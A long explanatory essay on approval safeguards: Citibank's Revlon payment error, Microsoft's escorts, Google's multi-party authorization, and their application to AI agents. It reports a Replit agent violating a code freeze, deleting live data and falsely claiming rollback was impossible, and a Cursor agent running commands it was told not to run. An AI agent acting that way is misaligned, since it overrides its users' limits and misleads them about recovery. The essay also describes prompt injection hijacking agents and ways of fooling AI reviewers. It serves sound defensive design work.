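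Citibank's error fell entirely under c. Catching it required different information, such as the amount that would leave the bank. All three people knew that this should be $7.8 million, but the actual amount was about 115 times as large. A junior clerk who knew nothing about Flexcube could have stopped the payment by comparing those two numbers, and so could a software rule that held any transfer larger than the amount on the payment notice.

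### Getting the money back

Some lenders returned roughly $385 million, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi's botched $500M payment*. Ten others kept about $504 million, and Citibank sued. New York law allows a creditor to keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake when the money arrived. In February 2021, Judge Furman ruled for the lenders. The transfers had matched the outstanding principal and interest to the penny, which made them look like a deliberate repayment.

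An appeals court overturned that decision on September 8, 2022 (Bloomberg, *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case*, 2022). It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment, and that they had no right to the money yet because the loan was not due. That December, all ten lenders agreed to return what they held (Insurance Journal, *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment*, 2022). Furman then dismissed the case, giving the parties 60 days to reopen it if the settlement fell through.

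Citibank recovered from a disastrous approval, but it took 28 months and the bank lost at trial first. Citibank could sue because the money still existed and the bank knew who had it. If the retailer's agent deletes the customer table and its backups, the retailer can't sue to get the data back, because nobody will have it.

### Tying the approval to the action

European technical standards already require the authentication code for a remote payment, such as an online purchase, to be linked to the amount and the payee. This is called dynamic linking. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the payer must see both while authenticating, and that changing either one invalidates the code. If a customer approves €40 to a bookshop, nobody can use that code to send €4,000 somewhere else. An ordinary one-time code doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms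 that somebody typed the right digits.

Only one of the rule's two parts, the display of the amount and the payee, would have helped Citibank. Its software executed exactly the entry that the three people had approved, so a tighter link between approval and execution would have changed nothing. The European rule covers customers who pay remotely, not a bank's own staff working through a loan system, but the same display would have shown the approver about $900 million and a list of outside lenders.

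An AI agent needs both parts because it can be wrong about what it is doing and can change its request after somebody approves it. Kodathala and colleagues describe a design in which a gateway, running on a computer the agent cannot reach, converts each proposed tool call into a standard description of its effect. The gateway builds the approval screen from that description, and the user's phone then signs a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the description. The gateway will execute a description only if its digest matches the signed one, which in practice means only if it is identical to the description the user approved. Each approval expires and works only once.

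This extends Silverlock's frozen request to the screen. The agent may add an explanation, but the gateway puts it in a separate box marked as untrusted. In tests reported in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues found that automated approvers caught far more discrepancies with a trusted display than with the agent's own account. No people took part, so the result does not show how well human approvers would do.

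The approval must also come from somewhere the agent cannot reach. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent has taken complete control of the user's computer. They require that the service carrying out the action accepts an honest person's approval, and that nobody can make it accept an approval the person did not give. They prove that no protocol can meet both requirements if the only participants are the person, the computer and the service. Everything the person sends passes through a machine the agent controls, so the service cannot distinguish the person's approval from the agent's imitation of it.

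A separate trusted device, such as a phone, can solve the problem, but Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that having one is not enough. The device must be able to prove to the service that it generated the key that signs the approvals. Otherwise the agent could register its own key and pass it off as the phone's. A confirmation box on the agent's computer does not meet this requirement, nor does a code sent to an inbox the agent can read.

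Someone who sees the agent's exact query may still misunderstand what it will do, as happened with the Flexcube entry. The retailer's trusted software could therefore count the matching rows and display on the approver's phone "permanently delete 40,000 customer records from the live database", followed by the date of the most recent order among them. After the approval, it could run the deletion as a provisional transaction and cancel it if the number of deleted rows differed from the number displayed.

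Somebody has to write such a description for every kind of action, which is manageable for payments and deletions. It is much harder when the agent proposes to run a 300-line script, because there may be no short summary that covers everything the script can do. The retailer might do better to refuse such scripts privileged access and offer the agent a few narrow tools whose effects the gateway can describe.

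Neither proposal ensures that the approver thinks about the request. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave out whether people engage with requests or rubber-stamp them, and the nurses in Sydney show how readily a checker agrees with a colleague. An agent's explanation, even in a box marked untrusted, primes the approver just as a colleague's remark about the syringe does. The retailer could hide the explanation at first and ask the approver to work out the expected number of deletions from the original task and enter it before the software shows the actual count. This would take longer than clicking a button, so the retailer would have to reserve the procedure for deletions it could not undo.

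## Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft maintained US Defense Department computer systems by having engineers in China and other countries work out what to do and Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the commands for them. The escorts often knew far less than the engineers they were checking, whereas two nurses who check a dose usually have similar knowledge. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley, 2025), a ProPublica investigation, disclosed the arrangement in July 2025.

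### From a ticket to a command

The systems ran in Microsoft's cloud and held the most sensitive unclassified government data, some of which directly supported military operations.

When something needed fixing, an engineer filed a ticket and met an escort in a Microsoft Teams chat, according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to trace a fault. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort copied and pasted them into the government's system with limited inspection. An escort who suspected something malicious could end the session and file an incident report.

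In principle this was a strong control. The escort had every command in hand before it ran, and could stop it by doing nothing.

The Defense Department required anyone handling sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, also required companies to show that people working with government data had the right authorizations and background checks. Microsoft met these requirements by putting a cleared American at the keyboard. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with the government, told Dudley that defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to do the maintenance. He considered that too expensive to do widely, and escorts became "the path of least resistance".

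The citizenship rule therefore determined who typed the commands, while an engineer whom the rule excluded still decided what to type.

### Cleared but often unqualified

Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts, advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour. The advertisement required a "secret" clearance but listed specific technical skills only as desirable. Many escorts had recently left the military, so they already had clearances, and some had little coding experience.

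"We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told Dudley. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if an engineer supplied a script called fix_servers.sh that did something malicious, the escort would not know. A script is a file of commands that run together, and its author can give it any name.

Erickson did not expect escorts to catch that. He thought their main job was to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and said the arrangement provided "a recording and a witness". That job is sensible and takes much less skill than judging code. How much a witness needs to know depends on the kind of wrong act they are watching for.

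| What might go wrong | What the witness has to do | Could a typical escort do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens a file of passwords | Recognize sensitive data on the screen | Probably |
| A command changes a server the ticket doesn't mention | Compare the command with the ticket | Sometimes |
| A script does something other than its name suggests | Read the script and predict its effect | Often not |
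| An update contains a hidden way in for an outsider | Study the update's code, perhaps for days | No, and many engineers would miss it too |

The answers in the last column are judgements based on the escorts' accounts, since nobody has published a test of how many bad commands the escorts caught. Critics worried mostly about the last two rows. David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, said one person in the pair was untrustworthy and the other was "not really capable".

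NIST's guidelines for maintenance at government sites already called for escorts who were cleared, authorized and "technically qualified". Microsoft could use paperwork to show that escorts met the first two criteria. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical skills and trained the people it hired, but the escort told Dudley that no training could cover such a wide range of work.

Unlike the Citibank staff, who felt sure they understood the payment, at least some escorts knew they did not understand the commands they pasted. Escorts could end a session if they suspected something, but they routinely saw commands they could not follow, and refusing all of them would have stopped much of the work.

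Microsoft replied that the escorts were only one layer of protection. It said that its overseas staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts were specifically trained in protecting data and preventing harm. It also cited security monitoring and automated code reviews meant to catch vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he helped develop the idea, added that Microsoft or the government could learn of problems from audit logs, and called the remaining risk "minimal".

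Other layers could catch what an escort missed, so the escorts' lack of skill doesn't prove that the whole system was insecure. But automated review helps only with the code that passes through it, and Microsoft did not say whether that included commands pasted into a live session. Logs usually help after a command has run. The escort who spoke to Dudley said that somebody would "absolutely" catch a malicious update, though perhaps not before it did damage.

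### What the Defense Department approved

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. Microsoft did not mention that those personnel could be foreigners working in China, or that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors.

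DISA accepted the plan. When Dudley asked about escorts, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen people and reported that nobody seemed to know anything about the escorts. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, an assessment company it hired and paid, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said it checked that companies documented their controls accurately, and denied that its assessments were for sale.

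Much like the escorts, DISA's reviewers had the authority to refuse but approved a text written by people who knew more about its subject than they did. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, blamed a failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question", but asking who the unscreened people were and where they worked would not have taken much expertise.

The escort had complained to Microsoft and to Insight Global's lawyers over several years. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, took his concerns to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the information to management.

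### Bans, audits and an unanswered question

On July 18, 2025, three days after Dudley's article appeared, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica reported that the company would not say what would replace them or whether it would keep using escorts. Microsoft had run a similar arrangement in a separate government cloud and suggested that it would also stop using engineers in China for the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce, according to ProPublica.

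Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, which MeriTalk reported took two weeks, and in August he announced that Chinese nationals would no longer service the department's cloud. According to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, he also sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, required an outside audit of the programme and of the code Chinese nationals had submitted, and told the department's own experts to investigate whether anyone had tampered with its systems. The letter was a warning, less serious than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract.

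Hegseth wrote in July that no foreign engineer from any country should ever maintain or access the department's systems, but in August his office told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might still be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure work, depending on their country, if they had "view-only" and not "hands-on" access. This condition changes less than it seems to, because DISA had already described the old arrangement as one in which foreign experts had no hands-on access and only advised the administrators who did the work. An engineer who can see the system and dictate commands to someone unable to judge them has most of the power of an engineer with direct access.

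In September the department changed its security requirements for cloud companies. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its systems, ProPublica reported, and an escort must be "technically qualified" in the particular code, system or technology. Companies must also log the identities of the escort and the person escorted, that person's country, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

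In December, Congress went further and required the department to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to its cloud, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analyst's summary, reports that the ban applies even when a US citizen supervises the person. The inclusion of indirect access matters because the engineers had worked through escorts. Published summaries disagree on whom the ban covers. GovWin describes a ban on citizens of those countries, whereas Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under GovWin's description but not under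 Nextgov's.

No public evidence shows that an engineer used an escort to harm the department's systems or steal its data. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails in an attack on Microsoft's systems. A federal review board blamed the company's security lapses, but the board's report did not mention escorts. Two former members told Dudley that they did not recall the board discussing escorts. The Pentagon did not answer when ProPublica asked in December about the status of its investigation and the audit. In July 2026, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had said it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

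That silence is consistent with either a clean result or a bad one. The lack of reported harm is also weak evidence that the escorts worked, because the escorts, who were best placed to notice a malicious command, often could not recognize one. The case shows a weakness in the safeguard but not whether anyone exploited it.

### Approving an agent's shell commands

Suppose the retailer now uses an AI agent to repair the servers that run its online shop. The agent runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and a store manager must approve each one first. When the checkout page fails, the agent writes a script called fix_checkout.sh and asks to run it.

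The manager is in the escort's position. Nothing runs without the manager's approval, but the manager cannot tell whether the script only repairs the checkout or also copies customers' card details to another server. Displaying all 300 lines of the script would not help, because the manager cannot read them. If the script does harm, the manager will look responsible for a decision the agent made.

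An outsider can also turn the engineer or the AI agent against the system's owner. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told Dudley that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security forces. A prompt injection hidden in an error message can hijack an AI agent that reads the message while looking for a fault. The attacker doesn't need a government's power to try this, and can target thousands of agents at once.

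The escorts worked at a much slower pace than someone approving an AI agent's commands might have to. Insight Global's roughly 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Even 999 would come to only about 20 per escort, or one per working day, although engineers in other countries may have added more and each interaction could include several commands. Approval fatigue therefore probably doesn't explain the escorts' trouble, since they seem to have had time to look. An agent that proposed a command every ten seconds would reach 999 in under three hours. The store manager would have the same gap in understanding and far less time for each command.

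Legal deterrence doesn't carry over to agents either. A log can deter a human engineer even if the escort understands nothing, because an expert might read it later and the engineer could lose a job or go to prison. This works less well on an engineer in China who is acting for the state, because American prosecutors would have trouble reaching that person. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, so the retailer should not count on the log to restrain it. The log can still help the retailer find out what went wrong, and the threat of a lawsuit may make the companies that build and run agents more careful.

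In other respects the agent is easier to supervise. It does not get impatient if an approver takes an hour, although customers still have to wait for the checkout page. The retailer can run the agent on the same fault a hundred times in a test copy of the shop and examine what it does, which no engineer would tolerate. The retailer can also require it to use short single commands instead of a script and wait after each one, though this requires many more approvals.

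### More skill, a shorter list or less access

The Defense Department's September rule calls for more skilled escorts, which is the most obvious fix. Erickson said that only the people who worked on the underlying cloud services knew how to fix problems with them. A fully qualified escort might be able to do the job alone, in which case the company would be paying two experts for one repair.

An honest repair, however, is often easier to check than to find. An engineer might spend a day tracing a fault to one wrong setting, and a competent colleague could confirm the correction in minutes. But someone can hide a back door in an update much faster than a reviewer can find it. Skilled escorts would catch many mistakes and crude attacks but miss some careful attacks.

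The cost is hard to estimate. If a qualified engineer spent an hour on each of 999 interactions a month, the work would occupy about six people full time. That seems affordable for a company of Microsoft's size and makes Crowley's objection look weaker. But six engineers could not know every service or cover every night shift, and the figure leaves out other contractors and engineers outside China.

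Escorts would need less expertise if they could run only a short list of pre-approved commands. Skilled engineers could decide in advance that an escort may restart a named service, display the last 200 lines of a particular log, or install an update that the company has already reviewed and signed. The escort would then only need to check that the command matched the ticket (the second row of the table). The list has to specify the details of each command as well as the type of action. A command that installs any update the escorted engineer chooses is nearly as dangerous as an open shell, because the update can contain anything.

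Somebody has to write and maintain the list, and it won't cover new faults. DISA said the department used escorted experts for "advanced problem diagnosis and resolution", which is the kind of work a list is least likely to cover. The retailer could let its agent use the list freely and send everything else to a qualified engineer, but this saves the engineer's time only if most repairs are routine.

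Removing the need for access avoids the question of whether the witness understands. The December law does this for people from four countries by forbidding their access, with or without an escort. It makes companies pay the labour costs that Microsoft had tried to avoid, and it does nothing about careless or disloyal engineers from other countries. Microsoft said it assumes anyone with access to live systems can pose a risk, whatever their location or role.

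A company can also keep whoever writes a repair off the live system. An engineer abroad, or an agent, could reproduce the fault on a separate copy filled with invented data, write the repair there and submit it as a proposed change. Qualified staff would still have to judge and test the code before installing it, but they could take days instead of doing it during a chat session. That delay is a problem when the shop is losing sales, and some faults appear only with real data and real traffic, so the company would still need someone on call with both access and expertise.

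## Google's second approver, and whether an agent can fill the role

Google's site reliability engineers keep its services running and, unlike many of Microsoft's escorts, understand the commands they type. Each service has a team of these engineers who can stop it, change its settings or access its data. One engineer can therefore do enormous damage, by mistake or on purpose, and so can an attacker who steals an engineer's credentials.

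The danger grows with the number of engineers. In *Zero Touch Prod*, a 2019 conference talk, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that each service has 14 engineers and that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. One team then has about a 1.4% chance of such an outage, and 100 teams together have a chance of more than 75%. These inputs are assumptions, but a company with 1,400 administrators can't rely on all of them always being careful.

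Google responded with a rule called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to a live system must be made by automation, checked first by software, or made by a person through an audited break-glass route.

### Stopping a job at Google

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google staff, describes the controls behind this rule. In one example, an engineer wants to stop a job on Borg, the system that runs Google's software across its data centres.

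1. The engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to a program called the Tool Proxy.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the group allowed to use the Borg tool.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a group of lead administrators. Google calls this multi-party authorization, and it is a form of dual authorization.
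4. If a lead approves, the proxy runs the command and sends the output back to the engineer.

Except in emergencies, the engineer cannot bypass the proxy, because the server rejects administrative commands from anywhere else. The proxy also gives the engineer no extra privileges, because it passes on the engineer's identity and acts only on the engineer's behalf.

The sample policy allows the Borg tool with any arguments, so the lead has to judge whatever the engineer typed. By June 2024, Google was describing proxies that accept only a predefined set of commands. Safe commands, such as listing a service's resource use, can run immediately, while deleting data or shutting down a service needs a second person's approval. Approvers don't have to read harmless requests, and the risky ones are easier to judge. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the 2020 book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues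 point out that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorizing when the tool does one small thing.

When work does not fit any predefined command, an engineer can request temporary membership of the group that controls a service. Membership typically lasts less than a day and requires a stated reason and another person's approval. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress.

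Software can check the reason if it is a case number instead of free text. For example, when a support worker views a customer's payment details under a case number, a program can confirm that the same customer opened the case.

An engineer could also try to avoid the proxy by hiding a deletion inside a new program and deploying it. To guard against this, Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains, Borg by default will not start a program with access to sensitive data unless it was built from code that a second engineer has reviewed. Google makes some exceptions, notably for experimental machine learning code, where reviewing every version before it runs is impractical and other controls replace review.

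### When the approver or the proxy is missing

Beekley and Bird (2022) describe in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* how their team at Google chooses a way to make a change. The team uses automation wherever it can. If there is none, an engineer uses a guided tool, and if no tool fits, a colleague approves a single command, which takes about a minute. The team still changes a few of its passwords and keys with approved commands, because automating the job would save only a couple of hours a year.

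Break-glass access is the last resort. An engineer on the team may use it only if an incident needs an immediate change, the tools cannot make that change, the approval system is down, and the engineer is entitled to the access. Someone from another team then asks the engineer for the reason. The team practises this procedure regularly because people get worse at procedures they rarely use.

The safeguards can fail during an outage. If the approval service is down, Czapiński and Wolafka suggest letting the engineer act alone with a written justification, which should probably also alert the security staff. If the proxy is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of the group with direct access.

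Google is stricter with the services that everything else depends on, such as those that establish identity. Even emergency access to them requires a colleague's approval. The only exception is when Google has locked itself out, and it keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend making some emergency routes available only from "panic rooms", specific places with extra physical security. A retailer could use such a room to stop an AI agent from opening the emergency route by itself, as long as nobody could operate the room's equipment remotely.

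### Thirteen percent of outages

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, engineers set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of postmortems (written reviews of past outages), and extrapolated the result to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka say the savings were significantly larger than the cost of adopting the rule, but give no amounts.

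The 13% covers the whole programme, including automation, software checks and limits on how quickly a change can spread, so it doesn't show how much the second approver contributes. It is also a judgement in hindsight about what the controls could have done, reported by people who were promoting them. Beekley and Bird report that, in practice, the number of individually approved commands fell by half in the year their team began enforcing the policy. This shows that people changed live systems by hand less often, but not how many outages that avoided.

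Google acknowledges that the system creates friction. Engineers have to wait for approval and often want to connect directly. Somebody also has to maintain the proxies and write their policies, which can contain mistakes. Barrett and colleagues warn that, without a culture that values careful auditing, audits can become rubber stamps and break-glass access an everyday habit. They add that an engineer may hesitate to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from "someone standing over their desk", and that the system has little value if the approver cannot comfortably refuse.

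Barrett and colleagues identify a weakness that adding approvers doesn't fix. If everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed computer, an attacker who can take over one can probably take over several, and could make a request on one machine and approve it on another. They found that giving staff a second, more secure computer, as some organizations do, is expensive and hard to sustain. They suggest having the engineer confirm very risky operations on a secured phone. Two approvers who use the same AI model have a similar problem, because whatever fools one is likely to fool the other.

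### Google's agents still answer to a person

Google already lets agents change its live systems. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and chooses repairs. A person must approve its repairs for critical operations, but it can carry them out alone for minor incidents. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, summarize the company's principles, which hold agents to the same security and safety requirements as people.

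AI Operator has no standing access and sends its requests to a separate gateway. The gateway does a dry run to predict a repair's effect without changing anything, confirms that the repair relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems too high for the agent to act alone, the gateway sends the request to a person. Engineers can also press a "red button" that pauses every agent's actions at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sometimes call the gateway an agent too, but they describe its safety checks as deterministic, meaning the same request under the same conditions gets the same answer.

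A person is therefore still the second approver for critical repairs, which may be hard to sustain as agents do more work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to multiply the volume of code by four to ten, and say that reading all of it line by line would lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping. The obvious substitute for the human approver is a second agent.

### Why a second agent may miss the same things

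Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that this substitute is weaker than it looks. Their agenda, by staff of the security company Irregular, the research organization RAND and several others, draws on the views of more than 20 experts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Multi-party authorization works because the approvers know different things and make relatively uncorrelated mistakes.
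2. Agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots.
3. The same malicious input may also fool several of them.
4. Giving an action to one agent and its review to another therefore provides less security than giving the two jobs to separate people.

They conclude that organizations should not depend on agent-to-agent review as a primary security mechanism. That leaves room for it as an additional check.

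*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make correlated errors, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a company that buys a more accurate reviewer may get one whose errors are more like the agent's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

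Malicious input makes the problem worse because the attacker can choose it. An attacker who finds a sentence that fools one copy of a model can expect it to fool another, even if the two rarely make the same mistakes on ordinary input. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection of code, but concedes that a planted comment could instruct the reviewing agent to approve a change it should block.

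Agents also often lack the different knowledge that makes a second approver useful. If a reviewing agent sees only the code, with no separate statement of what it should do, it can only check the code against itself, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents on finding known bugs. The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but found the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the author's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

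A company can fix some of this by giving the reviewer different evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites a test with 2,880 scenarios. Different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the check used independent sources. The retailer could give its reviewing agent the original task instead of the first agent's explanation.

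As a related precaution, Google strictly isolates the agent that writes code from the agent that writes its tests or reviews it. Isolation stops one agent's reasoning from influencing the other, but it can't remove a blind spot that both acquired in training.

### How much correlation costs

Suppose each reviewer misses a share m of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is

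m² + r × m(1 − m)

The m² term is the overlap expected by chance. The rest, r times m(1 − m), is the extra overlap from shared errors, where m(1 − m) is the variance of one reviewer's misses. The table uses m = 0.1 as an example.

| Correlation r | Both reviewers miss | Harmful actions let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 29 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

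A single reviewer would let 100 through. A second reviewer would catch 90 of those if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, but only 36 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. The 0.6 is also illustrative and is not the 60% from the leaderboard, which covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

The 0.21 is the average correlation that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured between the errors of ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Ten such judges provide about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones, because 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) is about 3.5. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), at a correlation of 0.5, agents built on the same components are worth at most two independent opinions, however many there are.

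A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If a person misses 30% of harmful actions but makes mistakes unrelated to the first agent's, the two together miss 3% (0.1 × 0.3), less than half as many as two agents whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.6.

People's mistakes are correlated too. The miss rates in the 2026 nursing trial (33.7% for one nurse, 22.3% for two) imply a correlation of about 0.49, more than twice the average among the AI judges. The comparison is rough, since the tasks were very different and some of the nurses' shortfall came from loafing. Still, it casts some doubt on the claim that two agents are less independent than two people. Gekker and colleagues provide no measurements comparing the two. Their argument is strongest for attacks, because an attacker can look for inputs that fool both agents.

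### What an agent reviewer does better

An agent can review a command in seconds, at any hour, and companies can run as many copies as they need. It does not get bored after the first hundred requests or worry about offending a manager. It could review the retailer's 200 daily deletions in minutes, leaving the second administrator time to look closely at a few. Gekker and colleagues accept that approval fatigue is a serious risk when people review everything.

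If the realistic alternative is no second review, catching 36 of every 100 missed actions is worthwhile. But that figure assumes each agent misses only 10%, and some miss far more. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review correct and incorrect versions of the same pieces of code. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the incorrect versions, while the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Judging a whole piece of code is probably harder than noticing that a command deletes the wrong table, so these rates may not apply to simpler approvals. Even so, a company should test a reviewing agent on the kind of work it will review before relying on it.

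An agent's approval can also make the administrator who reviews the request next more likely to approve it. The retailer could avoid this by using the agent only to reject requests.

### Acting first and undoing later

Gekker and colleagues favour human review, hardware-enforced limits and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has a stated property. A proof might show that an agent cannot write to the backup server, but it could not show that the retailer wanted to delete those 40,000 customers, so a person may still have to approve the deletion. They also recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, and designing approval screens that help reviewers quickly find the riskiest part of a request.

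The agenda discloses that some of its writers have a financial interest in its recommendations. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies, and one contributor co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for overseeing agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The conflict of interest matters more for what the agenda proposes to build than for its argument against agent reviewers, since other researchers can test that argument by measuring how often agents miss the same things.

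Another of the agenda's proposals reduces the delays that make human approval so burdensome. An agent would act before anyone approved the action, and the system would reverse it if a person later refused. At the retailer, the database could hide the 40,000 records from the shop but keep them for 30 days. The agent would continue working, and an administrator could review the deletion the next morning.

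Gekker and colleagues list three problems that designers still have to solve: deciding which actions are reversible, limiting the trouble of reversing them, and showing a reviewer a whole chain of actions. All three could arise at the retailer. If the agent next emails the customers to say their accounts are closed, nobody can unsend those emails. If some of the customers sign up again during the 30 days, restoring the old records creates duplicates. And by morning the agent may have taken 50 more steps that depend on the deletion, so the administrator has to judge them together.

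Google has a similar problem with software updates. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when agents make dozens of changes in quick succession, restoring an earlier version may also remove security fixes made since. They recommend switches that turn off one faulty feature without undoing the other changes.

The retailer could let the agent act provisionally only where the retailer has tested undoing the action, and hold emails, payments and data transfers until a person approves them. It should also decide what happens if nobody reviews the deletion within 30 days. Restoring the records would be the safer default, because if a request were forgotten, the retailer would keep its customer data and only have to use some extra storage and repeat the job.

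## Coding agents that damaged production systems

Coding agents deleted live data at two small companies, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both companies got their data back, though each at first had good reason to think it was gone. Press reports also blamed an agent for a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025, but Amazon disputes that AI was the cause.

### Replit and the code freeze

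Replit sells a tool that lets people build apps by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. After more than 100 hours of work over nine days, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

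After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit gave its development sessions direct access to production data, because the app used one database for both testing and live use, so the agent did not have to steal a credential or get around a barrier. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two databases, and had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes.

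The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll it back. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also reversed database changes. According to the software engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin tried this despite the agent's advice and recovered the data. The guide said that a rollback affected the development environment, which in this case presumably included the live records, since there was only one database.

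Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production databases and restrict the agent to development by default. Replit also promised a one-click restore, a planning mode in which the agent can only chat, and agent access to Replit's documentation. Replit first offered the separate databases as a trial feature for new apps. In October, Replit (2025) added a seven-day period in which its support staff could restore a deleted database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that they still gave users no way to enforce a code freeze.

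### Instructions and restrictions

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the model's conversation, and it presumably made forbidden changes less likely. But the database never received it and checked only the agent's credential, which allowed the destructive commands. A restriction such as a read-only credential would have blocked those commands regardless of how the agent interpreted the freeze.

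An agent that nearly always follows an instruction can still violate it during a long project. Suppose the agent respects the freeze in 99.9% of its decisions, and the failures are independent. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeating the warning may make each violation less likely, but the owner has no way to know by how much.

To enforce a freeze, Lemkin would have needed to revoke the agent's permissions to write to the database and to publish new versions of the app, and to prevent the agent from restoring them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a table's owner can always delete it, so revoking the agent's write permission achieves little if the agent's account owns the tables.

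Instructions are still useful because permissions can't express everything an owner wants. A database can block an agent from deleting customer records, but if the job requires deletions, only an instruction can explain which records the owner wants to keep. Instructions also have almost no downside, whereas read-only access prevents an agent from fixing data when that is its job.

Owners can also mistake an instruction to the agent for a limit that software enforces. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, advertised its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approved its plan. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the mode enforced its limits. An agent had acknowledged a user's order to run nothing, but then ran more commands. An owner can test such a mode by asking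 the agent to change a disposable file and checking whether the software blocks the change.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

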